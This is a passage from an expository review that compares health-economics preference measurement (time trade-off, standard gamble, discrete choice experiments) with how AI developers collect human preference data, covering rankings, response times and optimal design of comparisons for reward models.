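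Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In the usual time trade-off, respondents start from ten years with asthma and give up two years in exchange for better health in the other eight. If H is the weight of asthma, the gain is 8 × (1 − H) and the loss is 2 × H, and setting them equal gives H = 0.8. If losses count double, the equation becomes 8 × (1 − H) = 4 × H, and H falls to 0.67. Loss aversion also lowers the weight from the gamble, where a 90% chance of gaining 1 − H offsets a 10% chance of losing H. Doubling the loss gives 0.9 × (1 − H) = 0.2 × H, so H falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

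The third distortion, scale compatibility, is the tendency to give more importance to whatever the answer is expressed in. Time trade-off answers are in years, so people give more importance to years and trade away fewer of them, which raises the health state's weight. Gamble answers are probabilities, but each question involves three of them (the certainty of asthma, the chance of full health and the chance of death), and the bias depends on which one the respondent focuses on.

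| Distortion | Standard gamble value | Time trade-off value |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting of later years | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either way | Too high |

The gamble's biases therefore mostly push values upwards, while those in the time trade-off partly cancel out. Bleichrodt concluded that correcting time trade-off values for discounting alone may make them less accurate, because it removes the one bias that offsets the others.

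How fully the biases cancel depends on the size of each. In the asthma example, with 5% discounting, the true weight equals the reported 0.80 if people count losses at about 1.3 times their size. If they count losses double, the true weight is 0.72, so the reported 0.80 is too high even before any effect of scale compatibility.

### How the explanation has held up

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, ran the first direct test. They measured discounting, loss aversion and probability weighting in each of 97 students, then used these measurements to correct that student's standard gamble and time trade-off values. For slight problems with walking and usual activities, the average gamble value fell from 0.75 to 0.51 and the average time trade-off value from 0.67 to 0.49. After correction, the gap between the methods was no longer significant for any of the three health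 states.

This supports Bleichrodt's account of why the methods disagree, but it counts against the idea that the biases in the time trade-off cancel out. Correcting the time trade-off only for the way students valued years lowered the value from 0.67 to 0.61, and correcting it only for loss aversion lowered it to 0.54, so both biases had raised the value. The way students valued years probably raised it because losing the first years mattered more to them than losing later ones, which is the reverse of what discounting predicts. The study did not measure scale compatibility.

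The corrected numbers are hard to take at face value. A weight of 0.49 means slight problems with walking and daily activities remove about half the value of life, while the official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876. The gap also remained when the researchers fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using them point by point. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, especially when their corrections use the same measure of loss aversion and assume the same starting point.

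In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) repeated the exercise in interviews with 150 members of the Dutch public. Loss aversion was again common, and the median person weighted losses about twice as heavily as gains. But only 37% discounted later years, while 49% gave them more weight, and the average was close to equal weighting. Discounting therefore caused little downward bias to offset the upward bias from loss aversion, so the corrections generally lowered the values. The value of one moderately poor health state fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

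The interviewers also showed people the weights their answers implied and let them change any that looked wrong. People lowered weights more often than they raised them, which suggests that the upward bias is real, but their average for the same state fell only to 0.76. The formula probably corrects too much, though people may also adjust too little once they have seen a number.

Some respondents will not trade at all. In 15% of the valuations, people gave up no time, even though five of the six states were fairly serious. Such a refusal produces a weight of 1, as if the illness did no harm. One interview ended early because the respondent objected on religious grounds to trading years of life. Qualitative studies cited in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* suggest that people are particularly reluctant to give up a child's years, although loss aversion generally falls when people decide for someone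 else.

Later evidence indicates that most time trade-off values are too high, though standard gamble values are usually even higher. Bleichrodt's theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the two methods give different values than for justifying the time trade-off.

### Choices that include length of life

A discrete choice experiment can produce weights on the same scale without asking anyone for a number. The researcher adds length of life as an attribute, so people choose, for example, between ten years with severe pain and five years with slight pain. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, gave 1,799 people in the UK 15 such choices each, with lives of one, five or ten years. The score of an option was

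score = years × (0.393 − a deduction for each health problem)

A year in full health adds 0.393 to the score. Extreme pain deducts 0.197 a year, so a year with extreme pain and no other problem adds 0.196. Dividing this by the 0.393 for a healthy year gives a value of about 0.50. The division fixes full health at 1 and cancels the scale parameter. Because the score is multiplied by years, zero years score zero in any state of health, which sets the zero point without asking anyone to imagine being dead as one of the options.

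The weight is negative when the deductions add up to more than 0.393, as they do for 31.5% of the 3,125 states that the questionnaire can describe. The worst state has a weight of −0.845. These averages can hide sharp disagreement about which states are worse than being dead. In one task, the model's value for five years in a very poor state was −0.40, and its value for one year in a somewhat worse state was −0.22, which makes the single year the better option. Only a third of respondents chose it. Most of the others probably thought the first state was slightly better than being dead, in which case five years in it are better than one year in the worse state.

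People who won't give up time are still a problem for this method. Among respondents who saw at least one pair with different lengths of life, 16.7% always took the longer one. Some of them may simply have preferred it each time, because most people saw only a few such pairs and the longer life was often the better one. Because only 18 of the 120 tasks varied the length of life, the weight for a healthy year was also less precise than the other weights, and every result is divided by it. The formula counts all years equally, so it can also be distorted if people discount future years. Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2023) found in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health State Valuation* that 29 of 65 recent studies included duration, and that the field had no gold standard for placing choices on the 0-to-1 scale.

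### Stars and degrees of better

Star ratings can give AI developers some information about level, meaning how good an answer is, which comparisons leave out. If an annotator gives one answer four stars and another two, this suggests that the second is poor as well as worse. However, annotators use the scale differently, so one annotator's four may be another's three. The developer can correct for this by subtracting each annotator's average rating, but this also removes the information about level, because an annotator who saw only bad answers then has the same average as one who saw only good ones.

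Ratings have an advantage over pairwise comparisons when answers contain features that appeal to the judge without improving the answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added such features to answers and had language models judge them. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for absolute scores. Seeing answers side by side probably draws attention to any difference, relevant or not. Because the judges were models, these percentages may not hold for human annotators. Human ratings also have the problems health researchers found.

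In a graded comparison, annotators say whether one answer is slightly better or much better than the other, which adds information about strength of preference. A developer can use this by requiring a larger gap in reward for "much better", for instance by subtracting 1 from the gap before calculating the loss. A gap of 2 then produces a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training pushes the scores further apart. But the developer has to choose the number 1, because the annotator only said "much better". That phrase may also stand for different amounts when the answers are birthday poems and when they are instructions for taking a drug.

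### Choosing from more than two

Once an annotator has read four answers, giving more than one judgment takes little extra effort. The four answers form six pairs. Picking the best answer shows which is preferred in three pairs, picking the best and worst shows it in five, and ranking all four shows it in all six. Picking the best and worst is called best-worst scaling. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which people judge complete profiles, as an annotator would judge complete answers, though none of the 65 studies they reviewed had used that version.

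The logit model treats a ranking as a series of choices. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the first from all three is 67%, and the chance of then picking the second over the third is 73%. The chance of the whole ranking is the product of the two, 49%. Developers often break a ranking into pairs instead and treat each pair as a separate judgment, even though the pairs all come from one person's reading of the same answers.

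Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested whether it helps to train on a full ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) from pairs to choices and rankings among several answers. It trains the language model to maximise the probability of the recorded choice or ranking under an assumed model of how people choose.

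Tang and Feng tried two such models, the multinomial logit and Mallows-RMJ. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the answers. It assumes an underlying ranking in which each step down multiplies the chance of being picked by a fixed number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5, the chances for three answers are 57%, 29% and 14%. With two answers, the better one is picked 67% of the time, however much better it is. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring the size of the gap protects the method from noisy feedback.

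The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model supplied the preferences by choosing among up to five answers to each prompt. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers on three tests. AlpacaEval 2, one of these tests, also has a version that adjusts for length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

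| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO), pairs | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| DPO, top-two ranking split into pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Logit, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Logit, top two in order | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
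| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two in order | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

Six other baselines (CPO, IPO, ORPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and KTO) scored below the last row on every test. Tang and Feng call IPO the strongest rival and report a lead of 19.5 points over it on plain AlpacaEval 2. The lead over DPO, which developers are more likely to be using already, is 12.8 points. Tang and Feng count DPO as a special case of their own framework.

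The clearest result is that training on whole rankings worked better than splitting them up. The third and fifth rows use the same kind of ranking and the same logit assumption, but the model trained on the whole ranking did better on all four measures. The benefit of collecting more feedback is less clear. Under Mallows-RMJ, going from pairs to a top-two ranking added about 4 points on plain AlpacaEval 2, while replacing DPO with Mallows-RMJ on pairs added more than 8. Under the logit, a top-two ranking was no better than a single best choice. Asking for a top three or top four made little further difference.

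Adjusting for length shrinks the lead over DPO from 12.8 points to 0.7 and puts SimPO first, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. On two other base models, DPO or SimPO also won some of the comparisons. The rankings in this experiment came from a reward model rather than from people, and a person reading five long answers may forget the first by the time they reach the last. The results favour keeping a ranking whole if a developer already has one, but they don't show that human rankings are worth the extra reading.

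### What response times add

Annotation software can record how long each decision takes without giving the annotator extra work. Psychologists link decision time to preference through the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up while a person thinks, drifting towards the better option with some random noise, and the person answers when it reaches the limit for one of the two options. A larger difference in value makes the drift faster, so strong preferences tend to produce quick answers.

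*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the limits at +½ and −½ and the rate of drift equal to the gap in reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the exact chance of reaching the upper limit, and the gap equals the average end point divided by the average time. For a gap of 1, the better answer is chosen 73% of the time, so the average end point is 0.73 × ½ − 0.27 × ½ = 0.23. The average time is also 0.23 units, so the ratio is 1. For a gap of 3, the average end point is 0.45 and the average time is 0.15 units, so the ratio is 3.

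Response times are most useful when nearly everyone agrees. Raising the gap between two options from 3 to 6 increases the share of people choosing the more popular one only from 95% to 99.8%, so it takes many answers to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. But the average response time almost halves, from 0.15 to 0.08.

Response times may also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 people slightly prefer A, with a gap of 0.5, and 20 strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. A wins 51% of the choices, but the average gap favours B by 0.2. With one choice per person, the analyst sees only the 51% figure. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average gap from such data. The average may not be the right goal, though, because it lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority.

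*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a related method from economics and points out that even experiments not designed to study response times usually have time stamps, so old annotation logs could be useful too. But an annotator comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and a slow choice may only mean that the text was long or that the annotator took a phone call. People also read at different speeds, which matters when comparing strength of preference between people. *ResponseRank* reviews evidence that response times carry information about strength of preference, but also discusses complications in that relationship. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) avoids the differences between people by assuming that everyone shares one reward function, which is least plausible for contested values.

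### When a zero or a unit matters

A developer who only needs to know which of two replies to the same prompt is better can ask people to choose between them, because this doesn't require a scale with a zero point or a unit.

Choosing between two models is harder, because each may be better on different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that orderings alone can't determine which model a person would choose. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two people agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the poem, so they want different models. Any method that uses only their identical comparisons must pick the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them.

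Reward models learn the size of the gap between two options from how reliably people pick the winner, so a 95% majority implies a larger gap than a 73% majority. This reliability doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Almost everyone will prefer a poem without a spelling mistake, while annotators may split nearly evenly over two drug doses, one of them dangerous, because few can tell which. The reward model then learns a large gap for the poem and a small one for the dose.

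Pairwise comparisons don't show how much better one reply is than another, and this matters most when harms are rare and grave. Suppose a new model gives a slightly better reply in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 and dangerous advice in the remaining one. It wins 99.99% of comparisons. If each improvement is worth 0.001 units, together they are worth about 10. The new model is better overall if the dangerous advice does 5 units of harm, but much worse if it does 50. The comparisons would come out the same in both cases. To put both on a common scale, the developer needs somebody to judge how many small benefits would make up for one grave harm.

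A scale needs a fixed zero when the options differ in amount, such as years of life. Ten years in a health state weighted 0.8 are worth 8 healthy years, and fifteen years in a state weighted 0.5 are worth 7.5. Adding 0.2 to both weights changes the totals to 10 and 10.5, which reverses the order. This is why health economists are so careful about where they place "dead" on the scale. An AI developer faces the same problem when deciding whether a model should answer at all, because the value of an answer must then be compared with the value of not answering.

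Trade-off questions can establish both the unit and the zero of a value scale, but their biases are likely to be serious when the harms are rare or grave. People overweight small probabilities, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of harm. Some respondents will also refuse to accept a grave harm in exchange for any number of small benefits, just as some refuse to give up any years of life for better health.

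## Which comparisons are worth paying for?

Suppose a developer can afford 5,000 pairwise comparisons. A pool of 500 prompts with ten answers each contains 22,500 pairs of answers to the same prompt, so most pairs will go unjudged. Statisticians developed methods for choosing which questions to ask long before anyone trained a reward model. These methods use Fisher information, which measures how much a set of judgments reduces uncertainty about the weights.

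### The information in one answer

Let x be the list of differences between two options, attribute by attribute, and w the list of weights. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results gives the gap in score, which the logistic formula converts into the probability p of choosing the first option. Let y be 1 if the person chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is

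(y − p) x

The slope shows how strongly the answer pulls the estimated weights in one direction. At the true weights these pulls average out to zero, so statisticians measure their typical size by squaring them first. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer. Squaring the list x means multiplying every entry by every entry, which produces a table of numbers called the outer product of x with itself, written x xᵀ. The information in one comparison is therefore

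I = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

In one of the treatment choices above, the waits were equal, A was 10 points more effective and 8 points riskier, and 57% of people chose B. Here p(1 − p) is 0.244, so the information is 0.244 × 100 = 24.4 for effectiveness, 0.244 × 64 = 15.6 for risk, and 0.244 × 80 = 19.5 for the two together. The last number is large because both attributes changed at once. Someone who chose B may care a lot about risk or very little about effectiveness, and we can't tell which from this answer.

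With a single attribute, the table is just one number, d² p(1 − p), where d is the difference between the options. If the true weight is 1, the information depends on d as follows. The last column gives the number of answers needed to bring the standard error of the weight down to 0.1.

| Difference | Share choosing the better option | p(1 − p) | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
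| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 1,130 |

An answer is most informative, at 0.44, when the difference is about 2.4 and 92% of people choose the same option. Reaching the same precision with a near-tie, where the difference is 0.5, takes more than seven times as many answers.

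### Near-ties

We learn more about the weight from a question with a fairly predictable answer than from one that splits people down the middle. Suppose the weight were 1.2 instead of 1. At a difference of 0.5, the share choosing the better option would rise from 62.2% to 64.6%, which is hard to detect because the answers vary almost as much as coin flips. At a difference of 2.4, the share would rise from 91.7% to 94.7%, which is easier to detect because the change is slightly larger and the answers vary much less.

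The common advice to ask about near-ties comes from a different problem, measuring ability with tests. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, derives it for the Rasch model, in which the probability p of a correct answer depends on the person's ability plus the easiness of the item. Ability isn't multiplied by anything, so the information an answer gives about it is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The slides apply the same principle to pairwise comparisons, but there the weight is multiplied by d, the difference between the options on an attribute, and a near-tie on a single attribute requires a small d.

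When options differ on several attributes, the differences can be large and people can still split evenly between the options. For example, if one drug is much more effective but also much riskier, x is large and p can still be close to 50%. We can learn a lot from that choice about how the weights on effectiveness and risk compare. We learn little from a choice between two nearly identical drugs, which also splits people evenly, because x is small.

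### From one question to a set

The information matrices from separate answers add entry by entry. To compare sets of questions, researchers usually summarize each total matrix by its determinant. With two weights, this is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the square of the off-diagonal entry. It is large when the answers allow precise estimates of both weights. In the treatment example it is zero, because a single question can't separate the weight on effectiveness from the weight on risk, however many people answer it.

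Suppose two attributes each have a weight of 1 and options can differ by one unit on either. A researcher who can ask two questions has these possibilities, among others:

| The two questions | Determinant |
|---|---|
| The same question twice | 0 |
| Each attribute on its own | 0.039 |
| One attribute on its own, then a trade-off between the two | 0.049 |
| A trade-off, then a pair in which one option is better on both | 0.105 |

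A D-optimal design has the largest possible determinant, which minimizes the region of plausible weights. Researchers compare two designs by taking the ratio of their determinants and then its kth root, where k is the number of weights (here two). Asking about each attribute on its own is 61% as efficient as the design in the last row, so it would take about 65% more respondents to get the same precision.

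The last row also shows a weakness of the criterion. A pair in which one option is better on both attributes mostly measures how consistently people choose. Such a pair improves the determinant, but a researcher learns little from it about how much of one attribute people would give up for the other.

Other criteria summarise the table differently. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimality minimises the variance of the least certain weight or combination of weights. G-optimality minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction among all the options or pairs the researcher might want to score.

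The Stanford slides also give a simple formula for what one more question adds to the logarithm of the determinant:

gain = ln(1 + p(1 − p) × v)

Here v is the current variance of the predicted gap between the two options. If v is 4 and p is 50%, the gain is ln(2) = 0.69. The answer reduces v to 2, so asking the same question again gains only ln(1.5) = 0.41. This is why D-optimal designs tend to produce varied questions without a separate rule for variety.

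### Guessing the weights in advance

Calculating p requires the weights, which the survey is meant to estimate, so researchers have to guess them first. In *Discrete choice experiments*, a review of ways to construct designs, Alamri, Georgiou and Stylianou (2023) point out that orthogonal designs are D-optimal only if all the weights are zero and people choose every option equally often. Researchers still use these designs because good guesses are often hard to get. But using one amounts to guessing that the weights are zero, which is odd for attributes that were included because people care about them.

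If a researcher assumes every weight is zero, p(1 − p) is always 0.25 and the widest differences look best. In the example with one weight of 1, that researcher would choose a difference of 5 if that were the widest the levels allowed. Over 99% of people would then choose the same option, and each answer would give 38% of the information that the best difference would give.

A D-efficient design replaces zero with a better guess, often from a pilot. A Bayesian D-efficient design picks questions that do well on average over a range of plausible weights. The following table shows the efficiency of each approach if the weight is 1 and if it is 3. Efficiency is the information per answer as a share of the most that any question could give at that weight.

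| What the designer assumes | Difference shown | Efficiency if the weight is 1 | Efficiency if the weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight is 1 | 2.4 | 100% | 9% |
| The weight is 3 | 0.8 | 31% | 100% |
| Either is equally likely | 1.2 | 58% | 76% |

As long as the choice model is right, a wrong guess doesn't bias the estimated weight, but it can make the estimate very imprecise. At 9% efficiency, the survey needs 11 times as many answers. Underestimating the weight is the worse mistake here because it leads to questions that almost everyone answers the same way. The Bayesian design is never the best of the three, but it avoids both severe losses of precision.

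Real designs have a dozen weights, and the guesses for some will be better than for others. The health-data study described earlier used a small pilot to update its Bayesian design. This precaution adds little to the cost of a survey with thousands of respondents.

### Questions people can answer

These calculations assume that people answer every question equally well. Alamri and colleagues describe advice from psychology to use few tasks, with few options in each. They cite research indicating that more complex tasks strain respondents more and make their answers more random and the estimates less precise. They also report that two design specialists think tasks with fewer than five options work better in practice.

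The advice to keep tasks simple conflicts with the mathematics of orthogonal designs. When each task has two options and all preference weights are assumed to be zero, the optimal design makes the options differ on every attribute. In theory, researchers therefore lose information when they hold some attributes equal to make the comparison easier.

Whether they lose any in practice depends on the scale parameter, which describes how consistently people choose. Suppose a harder layout lowers it from 1 to 0.8. For a pair with a difference of 1 and a weight of 1, the information relative to the size of the weight falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The harder design would have to be about 44% more informative on paper to match the easier one. Comparing the two designs by their determinants misses this loss, because the usual calculation holds the scale constant.

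Time matters too, since annotators spend far longer on some pairs than on others. If one pair provides 0.40 units of information and takes five minutes, while another provides 0.20 and takes one, the second gives a developer who pays by the hour two and a half times as much information for the same money. The selection rules that researchers have tested on reward models generally measure cost by the number of comparisons rather than the time they take, so they may favour long or subtle pairs that are expensive to judge.

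The Stanford slides describe a rule that partly accounts for difficulty by favoring pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain but a person would find the answer clear. Each pair's score is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the person's preferences were known. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance for each option. If the two options are known to be equally good, the answer is a coin flip that provides no information, so the comparison isn't worth paying for. If the gap in value between them is instead equally likely to be +3 or −3, the person will choose the better option 95% of the time, and the answer provides 0.72 bits of information out of a possible 1.

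### The same formula in reward models

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of internal features. The vector x is then the difference between the features of two answers, and the formula for information stays the same. Several groups applied D-optimal design to reward models in 2024. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), the developer selects all the pairs before anyone labels them, which suits the usual practice of sending annotators one large batch.

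Scheid and colleagues leave out p(1 − p), so they need no guess about the weights. Orthogonal designs use the same simplification. They rely on a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that if a design can divide its effort among questions in any proportions, it is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal. The design that estimates the weights most precisely therefore also has the smallest worst-case uncertainty about predictions. Scheid and colleagues then bound the reward lost by picking an answer with the trained model instead of picking the best one, on the prompt where this loss is largest. They also prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

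Their analysis explains why the best answers aren't always the most informative ones to compare. Comparing two excellent answers with similar features reveals little. Comparing one of them with a mediocre answer that has quite different features reveals more, and it does no harm because nobody has to use the mediocre answer. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the developer already has, which is a strong assumption about human judgment.

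*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, ICML 2025; first released as *Reviving The Classics*) restores p(1 − p). Its method trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, uses it to estimate p for each candidate pair, then selects a batch with a high determinant for labelling and retrains the model. This is an approximation because it treats the last layer as a simple choice model and everything before it as fixed, although the features change at each retraining.

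Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues calculate how much each pair contributes to the determinant for the whole pool and take the pairs that contribute most. This is fast enough to run while a user waits. But the method compares each pair with the pool instead of with the rest of the batch, so two near-duplicates may both be selected.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. Two were D-optimal, one of which also accounted for earlier batches. The entropy rule picked pairs with p closest to 50%, while the maximum-difference rule picked pairs of answers with very different predicted scores. Another rule used only the spread of features. The others included a Bayesian rule that picked pairs likely to change the model's parameters, and a rule that picked a small subset of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

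In a small artificial example with two features, the entropy rule compared points along lines of roughly equal reward. The maximum-difference rule kept comparing extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rule often compared several varied points with the same anchor, which links them on one scale.

The main experiments used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and used each rule to choose from 20,000 candidate pairs. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

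Both D-optimal rules outperformed the others on both datasets and with all three models, and their results varied less from run to run. Shen and colleagues show these gains as learning curves averaged over five runs and do not calculate the percentage of labels saved. The D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches because the model could update its estimates of p more often. Retraining took only a few minutes, so a developer could use small batches if annotators are available throughout the project.

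### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, which increased the number of possible pairs in each round from 22,500 to about 25 million. With these pairs, learning was generally faster under every selection rule. The entropy rule improved most, but the D-optimal rules still did best.

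There are two likely reasons. Comparing across prompts allows larger and more varied differences in features, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. It also provides some of the missing links between prompts described earlier.

The result is less useful than it looks, because another reward model supplied the labels. Such a model gives every answer a score, so it can compare a birthday poem with advice about a drug dose as easily as it can compare two poems. But a person asked which of the first pair is better may not know what the question means. Some annotators might choose the answer that did its own task better, and others the one that matters more. Developers would need to specify which they want and check that annotators can do it consistently.

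### Language models and image generators

In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to direct preference optimisation, which uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward. If the last layer is again treated as a weighted sum, the formula for the information in a comparison is the same, except for an extra factor for how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They prove an upper bound on the largest error in the predicted log-odds. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

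They first tested two versions on preferences that they simulated from image-classification data. The better version needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to bring the largest error down to the level reached with 32,768 randomly chosen ones, a reduction of over 75%. However, it used stored answers to select the pairs, and is meant for developers who already have the labels and want to reduce computing time. The version that chooses pairs before seeing their labels was second best on this measure and never worse than random selection, though its advantage was smaller.

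On 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a stored preference dataset, the version with access to the answers was clearly best at assigning high probability to the recorded choices. It was much less clear which method identified the preferred answer most often. Kveton and colleagues think this is because many of the answers were about equally good, so small changes in the language model could reverse the predicted winner.

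*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applies optimal design to image generation. It aims to learn a user's taste, for example in sunny or medieval scenes, from a few choices. The method builds up prompts phrase by phrase, and at each of six steps the user picks one of four images.

Since the user's weights are unknown at the start, Schacht and colleagues assume that each image is equally likely to be chosen. They justify this by averaging over possible tastes, and under their assumptions the average probability for two options is exactly 50%. However, the information from a choice depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user chooses a given image, and the average of p(1 − p) can be well below 0.25, its value when p is 50%. If half of users choose an image 92% of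 the time and the other half 8% of the time, the average p is 50%, but p(1 − p) is 0.074 for every user. The approximation therefore overstates how much can be learned about someone with strong tastes by showing them very different images.

Even so, after 10 to 50 rounds of six choices, the method predicted about 60% of a simulated user's later choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. Selecting images at random did worse when there were fewer rounds. The same study describes a version that updates its questions after each batch, a step towards tailoring questions to one person.

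### Uncertain weights and unclear winners

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimality are the wrong criteria for choosing comparisons. They define the goal as predicting the preferred answer in every pair. Once the confidence interval for the difference in reward between two answers lies entirely on one side of zero, the winner is clear, however wide the interval is. D- and G-optimality reduce the width of the intervals regardless of whether the winner is still in doubt.

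Suppose one pair of answers has an estimated gap of 3 ± 1.5 and another has a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5, where each margin is two standard errors. The first answer almost certainly wins in the first pair, since the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5, but either answer could win in the second, where it runs from −0.3 to 0.7. The formula for the D-optimal gain gives 0.025 for the first pair and 0.015 for the second, so a D-optimal rule would choose the first pair for the next label even though its winner is almost certain.

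Zhao and Jun's practical rule subtracts the absolute value of the estimated gap from the half-width of the interval. The first pair scores 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule picks the second. They overstate slightly when they say that the older criteria ignore the location of the interval. The factor p(1 − p) does reduce the D-optimal score of a lopsided pair, from 0.13 to 0.025 in this example, but not by enough to change which pair that criterion picks.

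The difference can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap of ε. A G-optimal rule keeps dividing its labels almost evenly among the pairs, so the number it needs grows in proportion to d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops collecting labels for the easy pairs once the winners are clear, so the number it needs grows with d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 2,000 and 120, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. They chose this example to make the contrast as sharp as possible. In practice, pairs share features, so labels for one pair also help with others.

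In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a simple reward model on Anthropic's preference data in batches of 50 labels. The model predicted held-out choices better when their rule selected the comparisons than when random selection, D-optimal design or any of three other methods did. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels it collects, but their formula for this baseline does use them, through p(1 − p). The worked example suggests instead that D-optimal design stalls because it keeps refining its estimates for pairs whose winners are already clear.

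A second experiment used the reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with two other reward models as judges. Zhao and Jun's rule beat all five alternatives on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the experiment's confidence intervals included zero. In a third test, on synthetic data, the near-tie rule did by far the worst, because it used its labels on 40 hard pairs that all varied in the same direction and left most of the others uncertain.

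The two approaches are compatible because they serve different goals. A health economist who wants to know how much extra risk patients would accept for a given benefit needs accurate weights, so a pair that splits people 92 to 8 is useful even though its winner is obvious. D-optimality, or a Bayesian version of it, suits that goal. Someone who only wants to predict which of two answers people prefer can stop collecting judgments as soon as the winner is clear, and Zhao and Jun's rule is designed for that.

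Training an assistant falls somewhere between the two. Developers use reward models to rank answers, but the optimisation step also responds to the size of the gaps, so knowing only which answer wins isn't enough. Some wrong predictions also matter more than others. If the true gap is 0.1, about 52.5% of people prefer the better answer, and it would take some 1,600 labels on that pair alone to be reasonably sure which answer is better. Getting it wrong would make almost no difference to the user. Zhao and Jun count this mistake the same as one about a pair with a gap of 3, while Scheid and colleagues measure the reward lost, which seems closer to what a developer should care about.

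A sensible compromise would be to start with a D-optimal design, while all the weights are uncertain, and then move to pairs where the winner is unclear but matters. D-optimal design's early lead in Zhao and Jun's experiment supports starting this way. Someone would still have to judge which unclear pairs matter, because none of these formulas account for the stakes.

### Real annotators

In most of these experiments, no person answered the questions the method selected. Shen and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators. Schacht and colleagues used artificial preference formulas and GPT-4.1-mini, which received the same kind of questionnaire a person would. They say this avoided the ethical issues of research with human participants and made it affordable to test ten styles under many conditions.

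*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) also used a model called PairRM in place of annotators. Its method chooses pairs using the estimated uncertainty of the reward model's last layer, and a setting controls how far it favours strong answers over uncertain ones. Over three runs, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new preferences correctly after 1,400 comparisons, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. All five settings in the paper beat random selection.

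With 3,500 comparisons, the lead grew to 8.6 points (63.5% against 54.9%). This result comes from a single run, and Cercola and colleagues report the best of five settings. The random baseline also did slightly worse than it had with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests that chance played a considerable part. The researchers call tests with human raters an important next step.

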